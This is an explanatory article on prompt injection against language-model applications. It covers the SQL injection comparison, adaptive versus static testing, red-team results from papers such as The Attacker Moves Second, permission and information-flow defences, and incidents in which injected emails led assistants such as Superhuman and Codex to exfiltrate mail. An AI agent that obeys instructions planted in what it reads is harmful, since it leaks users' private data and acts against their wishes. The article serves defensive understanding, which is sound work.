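# Intuitive fixes for prompt injection and the case against them

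## What prompt injection is and why familiar repairs do not carry over

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that writes by continuing the text it receives. An attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV, and the model then acts against the wishes of the software's developer or user. The attacker doesn't need to write code, because the text can be ordinary sentences. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, ranked prompt injection as the top risk for language-model applications for the third year in a row. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) that recorded incidents are still relatively few.

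People new to prompt injection tend to suggest the same fixes: giving the AI only the permissions its user already has, telling it to ignore instructions in the material it reads, filtering the text, having a person approve each action, or using a second model to check the first. All are reasonable, and most have worked fairly well elsewhere in computing. How much each one helps here depends on what a language model receives when an application calls it.

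### One sequence of tokens

A chat window shows separate messages from separate speakers, but the model receives them as one continuous text. That text usually includes standing instructions from the developer, which the user never sees, followed by the user's request, and it may include outside material the software has fetched, such as search results or emails. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers from a company that distributes open AI models, explains that software turns the list of messages into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and adds special control tokens to show where each speaker's part begins. These control tokens are a convention that the model learns in training, and different models use different ones. If a developer leaves out the token that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead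 of replying.

Developers want these labels to establish authority as well as structure. The model should prioritise standing instructions over the user's request and treat outside material as information, not as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of the labels at all. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because only the labels varied, the classifier could not learn to rely on style.

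Ye and colleagues then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's own reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% when the researchers stripped out every label and 85% when they relabelled the entire conversation as user text. The internal signal depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on its label. The same was true in other models for text that sounded like a user but was labelled as outside material. In about 1,000 simulated attempts to steal data through an AI system, 2% succeeded where the classifier measured the least confusion between roles, and 70% succeeded where it measured the most. These measurements require access to a model's internals, so they come from open models, and closed commercial models may separate the roles better.

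### An assistant that can send mail

Suppose an email assistant can search and read one person's mailbox and send mail in that person's name. The user asks for a summary of the latest messages, one of which is from a stranger. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full text of the messages into one sequence and passes it to the model. If the stranger's message contains wording that the model treats as a request, the model may write a command to send an email, and the software will carry it out.

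The attack is more serious because the model can send messages. A model that can only write summaries might mislead its user. This one is an agent, meaning that it is connected to tools so that its output causes actions, and it could send the contents of the mailbox to the stranger. This is exfiltration, the security term for moving private data to a place the attacker can read. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a similar case in which malicious emails lead a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. The agencies also point out that each component a developer adds, such as web search or a memory store, is another place where an attacker's text can enter.

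Microsoft and several partners built a simulated version of this assistant and invited the public to attack it. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose email because injections of this kind work against real applications, and cite a flaw that Microsoft disclosed in 2025 (CVE-2025-32711). In two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 attempts. A participant controlled only the subject and body of one email. For the attack to succeed, the email had to come up in the assistant's search, get past the defence in place, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest scenario, that message had to contain a profit forecast from somebody else's email.

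Of 208,095 distinct texts, only about 29,000 made the assistant send the message, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Participants could not see the assistant's replies, but the organisers told them which stages each attempt had passed and did not penalise failures. A real attacker would get less help, but would need only one text that works.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

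The stranger's email is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker only writes something that the assistant later reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the application's own input box. For example, a user might make a company's translation page produce something other than translations, in which case the victim is the company.

A jailbreak differs from prompt injection in that the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its maker's rules, for instance by explaining how to build a weapon. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that he often saw the two terms confused (Willison, 2024). Under his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, count some jailbreaks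 as injections, namely those where a user's message imitates the developer's instructions.

The distinction matters for defence because a model can often refuse a jailbreak by recognising its subject, but the subject of an injected request gives no such clue. An email assistant routinely forwards budget figures, and doing so is an attack only when the wrong person asked for it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, tests this with 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal is a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Knowing what malicious requests look like is little help to a model here, so it has to stick to what its own user asked for.

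### The name and the comparison with SQL injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and named it "prompt injection". Developers were already selling software that pasted a customer's text onto the end of a prewritten prompt. Within the week, Twitter users got a recruitment company's automated account to post threats and an absurd accusation against a US senator.

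Willison took the name from SQL injection, and the parallel caught on at once; Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) opened with it on 16 September. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website takes whatever a visitor types in the username box and pastes it into a command that looks up that user. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it, which can let them read or destroy records. Goodside's example has the same flaw, because a program joins its own instructions to a stranger's text and the system that receives the combined text acts on both.

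Parameterised queries dependably prevent injection in databases. The developer writes the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text as a value to look up. The engine cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever the visitor types, so the developer does not have to foresee the attack.

Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one channel for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately, but it was just as open to injection through the data channel. Goodside tried the older remedy of putting untrusted text inside quotation marks in a strict format, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon got around it. By April 2023 Willison had added a note to his original post calling separate channels "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the model designs of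 the time.

The reason came up in the first week, when Willison's *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) quoted an engineer known as glyph. Glyph observed that the classic repairs work because classic injection is a mistake of syntax: "correct the syntax and you've corrected the error." A parser can use SQL's grammar to determine exactly where a value starts and stops, but English prompts have no such grammar, and models are meant to respond to plain requests. Willison also worried that a developer who has somehow made a prompt safe must start again with each new version of the model, which may interpret the same words differently.

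Three years later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's advisory body on computer security, concluded that the comparison with SQL injection had itself become dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, reported that many professionals with a background in web security thought the two problems were the same. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. Some processors enforce a similar one in hardware by tagging each area of memory with its purpose. David C finds no such distinction to enforce inside a language model, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions, marking which text is data, and scanning for attacks all try to impose a boundary between instructions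 and data on a system that has none.

David C would prefer to class the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm, and that an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk should perhaps not use a model for the job.

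Nobody has proved this argument, and David C hedges it, writing that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The results from Ye and colleagues fit it well, since role labels are the nearest thing a model has to a parameterised query, and style overrode those labels in the models they examined. Training still helps, and the figures from Kurakin and colleagues show that newer models resist injection far more often than older ones. But training only makes resistance more likely and does not enforce it as a parameterised query would. The argument also applies only to the model, and the ordinary software around it can still block an email.

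David C's worry about the comparison also draws on the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when a great many websites used databases and few had protection. The fix became standard only after a decade of breaches. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, and they have no equivalent fix for prompt injection.

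### How researchers test a defence

A defence's failure rate is usually measured as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches their goal. That rate depends heavily on who is attacking.

A static test runs the defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In the threat model of *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a static attacker writes the text in advance and never queries the system, while an adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the text. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and for several years most published defences relied on them. The standard example is AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated office and travel tasks that includes attack texts.

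The weakness of testing against a fixed list of attacks is that a defence can learn the list. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their LLMail-Inject contest against models that fall to fewer than 5% of attacks on the older benchmarks. GPT-4o failed on 58% of the emails and GPT-5 mini on 47%. Nobody had revised the emails for these models, so this was still a static test, but the list was far more varied and had been written by people trying to win. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) went further and tested nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check the model's outgoing text.

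Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. Kurakin and colleagues count a scenario as lost if any attempt within the attacker's limit succeeds. By that measure, the same attacker succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within all 320. A success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts, which vendors and researchers often leave out of the headline.

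### *The Attacker Moves Second*

Ye and colleagues, Kurakin and colleagues, and David C all refer to *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out to show that published defences looked strong because their inventors had tested them weakly. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich, Northeastern University, the research programme MATS, the company AI Sequrity and HackAPrompt, which runs contests in attacking language models. The result carries some weight because three of the largest AI developers contributed staff to the project, even though it reflects poorly on their own products.

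The paper covers 12 defences. Three work by wording the prompt more carefully and three by training the model on examples of attacks. Four are detectors, separate classifiers that label text as safe or as an attack. The last two use a test hidden from the attacker to look for signs that the model has strayed from its task. Ten of the 12 deal with prompt injection, and the other two with jailbreaks.

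Against these they set four families of attack:

- gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal mathematics to find effective text;
- reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model improves through reward;
- automated search, in which a language model proposes variations on earlier attempts;
- people.

For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work. The human part was an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

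The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Contestants beat every challenge. Of the 29 scenarios where the researchers could compare methods, the contestants together broke all, the best single contestant broke 75%, and the automated search broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Adaptive attacks also outperformed static ones when no defence was added. Against GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded on none of the tasks, while the search succeeded on 75%.

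Nasr and colleagues systematically tested only single defences. They write that adding more detectors does not fix the weakness, but Abdelnabi and colleagues found in the email contest that stacking several defences significantly reduced attackers' success. Nasr and colleagues also followed each defence's original set-up, so the benchmarks differ and the results are not a sound basis for ranking the defences.

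The 90% figure also leaves out considerable variation between models. When the defended model was GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 47% to 81% of tasks, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would close that gap, which is plausible but still a prediction. The contest's success rate is much lower when measured by submission instead of by scenario. For most combinations of model and defence, under 15% of entries worked. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates the chances of an attacker with one try, but not those of an attacker with five hundred.

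The team also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, fed the detectors' confidence scores back to the search, and let contestants watch the agent's reasoning and actions live. They did this to learn whether a defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need. A stranger writing to the email assistant would not see the scores or the agent's reasoning and actions, although someone with an account on the same product could practise on their own mailbox.

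Nasr and colleagues also excluded designs such as CaMeL, in which the system settles its plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. They remarked that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. The 12 failures are therefore evidence about defences that try to make a model, or a classifier beside it, recognise or resist hostile text, but not about defences that use ordinary code to restrict what the system can do.

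Models have improved a great deal since. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks written by people in an earlier public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Anthropic's Claude. Their own attacker, a team of AI agents that share notes, did better, and its success depended heavily on the model running it. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack devised by smaller Gemini models, but only 87% of those devised by another copy of itself. Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted 5% or less. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's usual protections around Gemini, so the Gemini figures describe the models alone. They conclude that developers should probably not rely on hardening the model by itself.

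## Giving the AI the same permissions as the user

Hostile text will sometimes fool the model, so one proposal is to limit what the model can reach. The agent gets only the permissions of the person using it, and ordinary code enforces them, as is common in web applications.

In *AI Agents Security*, Oren Eini of the database company RavenDB calls giving an agent the user's permissions the "on-behalf-of" concept. Eini thinks developers are wrong to treat an agent as part of their own system because they built it. They then have to control it with a smarter model, or with a second model that checks the first, and both cost money. Eini would have companies treat the agent as an untrusted outsider, much as a prison lets a defence lawyer see a client without expecting the lawyer to take the prison's side.

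In Eini's example, an online shop's agent can read the current customer's invoices and search the product catalogue because the customer can already do both. It can check whether an item is in stock but not how many the shop has. It cannot change records directly, so it has to add items to the basket through the same interface as the website, with the same business rules and the same log. If a customer persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the server refuses the request, just as it would if the customer edited the customer number in a web address. Eini says any trouble falls on the user who tried to cause it.

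The proposal has an advantage over better prompts and better training because a permission check gives the same result on the five-hundredth attempt as on the first, and a new version of the model doesn't weaken it. It also corrects the common fault of giving agents too much access. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default have full access to every connected tool and all the data behind it, even while an attacker may be steering them.

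### Keeping one user out of another's data

The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant that let patients log in to a website and ask a chatbot about their records. The chatbot ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and looked up records with a tool that took a patient number. In the first version, the tool returned whatever record the model requested, so a patient could read a stranger's history just by asking. Quarkslab then told the model, in the developer's instructions, to open only the current patient's records. The plain request stopped working, but an indirect injection in a file still extracted the stranger's record.

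The fix was a few lines of code inside the tool that compared the requested patient number with the one in the login session and rejected the request if they differed. Quarkslab also offers a shorter version that takes the number straight from the session, so the model doesn't choose it. With the check in place, the injection failed even when Quarkslab went back to the weaker instructions. A newer model might have resisted the injection without the check, but the check removes the need to rely on that.

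Meta left out a check of this kind on Instagram. In March 2026 it introduced an AI support assistant that could help people who had lost access to their accounts. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026) quotes a post in which the company had promoted its AI support as a way to prevent account takeovers. Attackers found that they could name someone else's account, ask the assistant to use their own email address, and receive what they needed to reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the attackers briefly defaced the Obama White House account and that of the Space Force's chief master sergeant with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken short usernames that could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

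The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that 20,225 people were affected and date the breach to 17 April, six weeks before Meta discovered it. The true number may be lower. In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. Meta also wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that more users were losing access the day after a spokesperson said the problem was fixed.

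Meta maintains in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly" and blames a bug in separate code, which never compared the address in the request with the address on the account. The company has an interest in clearing its AI product, but its explanation supports Eini's argument. Willison (2026) thought the episode hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers had simply asked for what they wanted. Someone who is locked out of an account hasn't yet proved who they are, so "the user's permissions" are those of an anonymous stranger. A stranger may reasonably request a reset link only to the address already on file, a limit Meta said it would enforce before relaunching the tool. Accounts with two-factor authentication stayed safe because the login system required a second proof of identity, which the assistant could not waive.

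### The confused deputy

In the medical and Instagram cases, the person giving the assistant orders wanted something that belonged to somebody else. In an indirect injection against an email assistant, the user is the victim, and the stranger who wrote the message wants the user's mail. An assistant with exactly the user's permissions can read every message in the mailbox and send any of it anywhere, because the user can, so every step would pass Eini's check.

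The idea of the confused deputy, which David C applies to language models, helps to explain why. It comes from a story Norm Hardy published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy had seen it happen about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

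A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to access that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead and let it overwrite the bills. Hardy explained that "the compiler runs with authority stemming from two sources". It had the customer's authority for one job and Tymshare's for the other, and it had no way to indicate which it was using.

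Hardy considered the obvious patches and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to write in its home directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to keep the list up to date. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to "switch hats" and open a file on the customer's authority alone, so that the request for the billing file would fail as it should. But some applications turned out to need more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

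Under Eini's rule, the agent always acts with the user's permissions, which would have saved Tymshare's billing records. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy problem as an agent using a resource that it may use but the user who gave the order may not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for everyone's salary. If the agent's permissions are identical to the user's, no such resource exists, so this kind of confusion is impossible.

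The email assistant is confused in a different way. It works for one person and uses only that person's authority, so it has no second authority to give up. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), a traditional confused deputy is unclear about whom it serves, while a language model is unclear about what the person it serves intended. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result as a corrupted chain of command, in which the attacker initiates the action and the user supplies the authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore uses a wider definition, covering any agent that an attacker manipulates into misusing legitimate authority: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The two definitions probably account for some of the disagreement about Eini's proposal, which solves the problem completely under the narrower definition but hardly at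 all under the wider one.

More careful identity checks don't stop prompt injection. In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale describes an agent that reads a PDF containing hidden instructions and then changes a customer's email address. Every credential is valid and the record of who delegated what to whom is intact, although nobody asked for the change. Kale proposes that software outside the model record the user's request and the operation it calls for, sign that record, and attach it to each tool call. A tool would then refuse any operation that didn't match the record.

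This should work for a request such as "change my delivery address", which specifies the action. It is harder to apply to "deal with my new mail", because what the assistant should do depends on the contents of the emails.

### Risk to the user and risk to the system

Readers raised much of this with Eini in the comments under *AI Agents Security*. One of them, Henry, agreed that an on-behalf-of agent could do only what the user was allowed to do, but pointed out that this included things the user would never choose to do. Henry imagined customers copying a shared prompt that looked helpful but contained hidden instructions to spend their money. The purchases would go through because the customers were authorized to make them. Henry added that a model might also do something damaging without any attacker, such as multiplying a user's automatic monthly contribution by ten.

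Eini accepted this and replied that the important question is whether the danger is "a user risk or a system risk". A caller who pretends to be a grandson and persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards harms only her, but if the same caller can persuade her bank's teller, every customer is at risk. An agent acting on a user's behalf can be fooled only in the way the grandmother can, so the harm stays within that user's account.

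Henry found the distinction useful but worried about users who are insiders, such as a bank representative, someone in personnel, or a developer with temporary access to live servers. An agent acting for any of them has the same inside access. Giving the agent the user's permissions limits the harm to whatever that user can do, which in some jobs is a great deal.

Another reader, Jason, objected that the shop's agent would not be confined to the customer's own material. Product reviews come from other customers and descriptions from outside sellers, and any of them could contain an injection. Jason gave the example of a customer asking for only the drills without complaints about overheating, which is the kind of job language models are good at. Answering that one request and stopping would be fine. But if the customer then used the same session to manage the account or change the basket,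 anything the model had taken in from the reviews would still be in its context. Jason thought a shop might protect its own systems this way and still be legally liable to its customers.

Eini conceded that the technology has no real separation between commands and data, and relied instead on the shop's limited set of actions. For example, the code that adds items to the basket should reject alcohol if the customer is under 18, whatever the model outputs. This works for age checks, but it doesn't stop an injected review from making the model add a drill the customer never asked for, because a drill is a valid purchase and the basket code can't detect what prompted it.

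Eini's shop is fairly safe mainly because its agent can do so little. It can look at one customer's orders and fill a basket, which the customer can inspect before paying. An email agent with the same permissions as its user can read years of private correspondence and write to anyone. Separating risk to the user from risk to the system is also less reassuring for an email company, because its customers pay it to look after their mail.

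### The Superhuman leak

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (January 2026) describes such a failure in Superhuman, an email application with a built-in assistant. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, placed an injection in an email to a test user, who then asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant found the message along with the user's other emails and sent their contents to a form that the researchers controlled. The user didn't have to open the hostile email or approve anything. A single response leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and PromptArmor confirmed that it could extract several sensitive messages in full, including financial, legal and medical ones.

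A permission check like Eini's would not have caught this, because the user had the right to read every leaked email and to send it to anyone. Willison traced the leak to a rule that let the application load images from a Google address, which could also receive data.

The leak was a demonstration by researchers at PromptArmor, who reported it on 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on the next working day, and the two companies disclosed the leak together on 12 January after further repairs. PromptArmor found a similar weakness in the document editor of Grammarly, Superhuman's sister product, but rated it much less serious because the AI there seemed to process only the open document, which rarely combined private data with text from strangers. Superhuman Go, an agent that reads web pages and connects to email, calendars and payment systems, routinely combined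 the two. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a similar attack on OpenAI's Codex agent. A malicious email got the agent to leak the complete contents of other emails and, as with Superhuman, no one had to approve it.

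### Dropping to the author's privileges

David C at the NCSC recommends a different rule, which came out of a conversation on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". David C calls this attractively simple. A company wouldn't let a random member of the public operate its internal tools, so it shouldn't let a model operate them while reading that person's email. The rule assumes the worst case, in which an attacker who can inject text has, in effect, direct access to every tool the model can call.

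Eini's rule and the amended rule both use ordinary permission checks, but Eini's applies the permissions of the person who made the request, while the amended rule applies those of whoever wrote the text the model is reading. Under the amended rule, the email assistant starts with its user's full authority but has only the stranger's once it opens the stranger's message. A stranger has no right to search the mailbox or send mail from it, so the assistant can't do either, though it can still show its user a summary. In Eini's shop, the agent could read the reviews and list the drills that don't overheat, but it could not then add one to the basket, because the reviewers have no rights over this customer's basket.

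A model often reads text by several people at once. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labelling each piece of data with everyone who could have written it. When the model combines text that Alice might have written with text that Bob might have written, the output's label lists both, because either could have influenced it. Under the amended rule, the model may do only what Alice and Bob are each allowed to do, so every new author can reduce its permissions.

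*ClawMMU* (2026) identifies the principle as the low-water-mark policy from Biba's 1977 security model, under which anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) breaks it into two parts. Reading less trusted material lowers the reader's trust level, and a reader whose trust level has been lowered may not authorise an important action. An agent needs both parts, since the first only records the contamination and the second blocks the action. *ClawMMU* extends the policy to an agent's stored memory, where each note takes the lowest authority of anything that went into it. Otherwise a hostile email could affect a session that began long after the agent read it.

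The rule depends on knowing who wrote each piece of text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most designs trust whatever the user enters, although the user may have pasted in text from a stranger. The software would then give the stranger's words the user's full permissions.

Even with accurate labels, the rule blocks a lot of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft measured this on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. They labeled data as trusted or untrusted and stopped the agent from taking consequential actions once it had read anything untrusted, though they relaxed this restriction for some tools. They also restricted who could receive confidential data. Against an ordinary agent without these checks, 152 injections succeeded, compared with none when the checks were in place. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but rewording them would not have changed the labels. The researchers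 then removed the attacks and counted how many of the users' own tasks the agent completed.

| Type of task | Completed without the checks | Completed with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work, including email | 75% | 37% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% |

Travel tasks did better because the policy let many of their tools run after the agent had read untrusted text, provided no confidential data leaked. Banking tasks did badly because many of them involve reading a file and doing what it says, such as paying a bill. Reading the file removes the agent's authority to make the payment, even when the bill is genuine and the user wants it paid. This problem has little to do with how the test was set up.

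A strict version of the rule also blocks ordinary requests to an email assistant. Costa and colleagues consider a user who wants the top three emails summarised and sent to a colleague, and another who wants a calendar entry made if any of the three contains a meeting request. Both requests fail because the agent has to act after reading what other people wrote. The team's design, FIDES, recovered some of the lost tasks by hiding untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions. With its checks on, it completed 59% of the office tasks, 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks, well below the unprotected agent.

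Agents that operate a computer by reading the screen quickly run into the problem because a single page may show the site's own buttons next to comments from strangers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) concludes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would protect the agent's integrity but make it useless. It proposes confining the agent to trusted sites and masking whatever other users have written there. The integrity guarantee fails if the masking misses a comment and an attacker's text reaches the model, while masking too much may hide a button the agent needs.

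## Telling or training the model to ignore injected instructions

Restricting an agent's authority whenever it reads a stranger's text prevents a lot of useful work, as the AgentDojo scores for banking and Slack show. These restrictions would be unnecessary if the model ignored instructions in material it was only meant to read. A developer can ask the model to do that in a sentence or two, or the company that makes the model can train it to, at much greater expense.

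### Warnings, markers and reminders

Developers usually put such a request in the system prompt, which holds their standing instructions. The developer of the email assistant might write that emails are only information and that the assistant must never act on requests inside them. There is good reason to expect this to work, because developers already use the system prompt to set a model's tone, its language and the subjects it avoids, and models mostly comply. A warning also takes little effort to add and needs no new software.

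Developers began writing these warnings around the release of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, when they noticed that a system prompt could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. According to Nasr and colleagues, the first warnings were very short, such as a line turning off web browsing, and attackers quickly learned to cancel them by writing the opposite. Nasr and colleagues cite later public contests, HackAPrompt's in 2023 among others, for the finding that skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better than automated attacks. The models in that contest are now outdated, but the finding is one reason the same team included human attackers when it tested newer defences in 2025.

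By then, developers commonly refined the plain warning in two ways. One, spotlighting, marks the text so that the model can tell which parts to trust. This seems sensible because the model receives everything as one sequence and may lose track of where an email starts and stops. Microsoft uses spotlighting to set untrusted input apart, along with hardened system prompts and several other layers of defence, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Nasr and colleagues tested a version that puts the markers around the trusted text instead and tells the model to pay extra attention to it.

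Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the request is the last thing the model reads before it answers. Without the repetition, when the email assistant reads a long thread, thousands of words may separate the request from the start of its answer, and the last thing it reads may be a stranger's demand.

Nasr and colleagues added spotlighting and sandwiching, separately, to an agent working on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The benchmark's own fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The team's automated search, which revised its attacks in response to each defence, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the team's contest produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. Fewer people may have attacked sandwiching, so the lower count doesn't show that it is the better defence.

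One of the attacks that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to finish before it could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help here, because the model is still working on that request, and the attacker has only added a false requirement to it.

The team found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them. Better wording doesn't seem to solve the problem either. A third defence, RPO, uses optimisation to find the most protective prompt. It deals mainly with jailbreaks, and an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning broke it 98% of the time.

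Ye and colleagues found evidence about why wording protects so little. They placed one fixed command inside 212 different framings and measured how strongly an open model's internal activations represented the command as coming from the user. Framings that plainly stated that the text came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the 5% with the strongest effect. A developer's warning is also a plain statement about who wrote which text, so an attacker can counter it with a false one. Unguessable markers are harder to copy, but an attacker may not need to copy them if an ordinary sentence has much the same effect.

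The same researchers studied why system prompts lose priority as they get longer. They found that text registered less strongly as the developer's the later it appeared in the sequence, and that inserting genuine system labels further along made no difference. A developer who adds a warning after every new attack may therefore be putting the later warnings where they have the least effect.

### Training models to rank their instructions

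Warnings work only if the model already gives the developer's words more weight than a stranger's. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank the developer first, the user second and outside material last, an order they called the instruction hierarchy. A model trained this way should treat an instruction in an email as information about the email. If the user asks what the email says, the model can report that the sender wants a payment, but it shouldn't make the payment.

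Unlike a prompt, training benefits every developer who uses the model without requiring them to write anything, and a model that has seen many examples might learn a general habit of resisting attacks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But Ye and colleagues review several later studies that found this habit to be inconsistent. When researchers moved an instruction from one role to another, the model's output often stayed the same. Another group found that training models to separate roles could teach them to rely on position instead. For instance, if the legitimate instruction always comes first in the training examples, a model can get every example right by following whatever comes first, without learning anything about who wrote it.

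StruQ, short for "structured queries", comes closest to the database remedy that Willison hoped for in 2022. It divides the input into instructions and data and trains the model to follow only the instructions. Unlike a parameterised query, it relies only on training to stop the model from obeying the data. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker who controlled the data could make the model output a set phrase instead of the right answer. Their attacking model succeeded in every case they tried, usually by imitating the developer's instructions.

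MetaSecAlign is a more recent defence of the same type, meant for agents. Its training builds on preference optimisation, in which a model sees pairs of responses and learns to favour the better one, here the one that sticks to the user's task. Fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, but the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The gap is almost the same as for spotlighting and sandwiching, even though training a model is far more work than editing a prompt.

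Nasr and colleagues explain the failures by comparing them with earlier research on image recognition. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and researchers tried to fix this by training classifiers on altered pictures. Classifiers trained on pictures altered in advance learned to handle those pictures but soon failed on new ones. Lasting improvement came only from computing new attacks against the classifier throughout training, and even then it covered only the kinds of alteration used in training.

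That last limit is a bigger problem for language than for images. Researchers working on images could specify what they were defending against, such as any change too small for a person to notice. An injection can be any text, and the attacker's goal can be anything the agent can do, so there is no obvious set of attacks to train against. Overfitting also does more harm in security than elsewhere. A spam filter that overfits to last year's spam still catches some of this year's, but an attacker who can experiment will look for the cases that the training missed.

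### Role confusion

Suppose a web page contains a hidden request for a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore it. The model may have recognised that the request is part of a web page and has no authority, which they call role perception, or it may have learned that requests for password files are usually attacks, which they call attack memorisation. Both look the same in a test that uses familiar attacks, but only role perception should carry over to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

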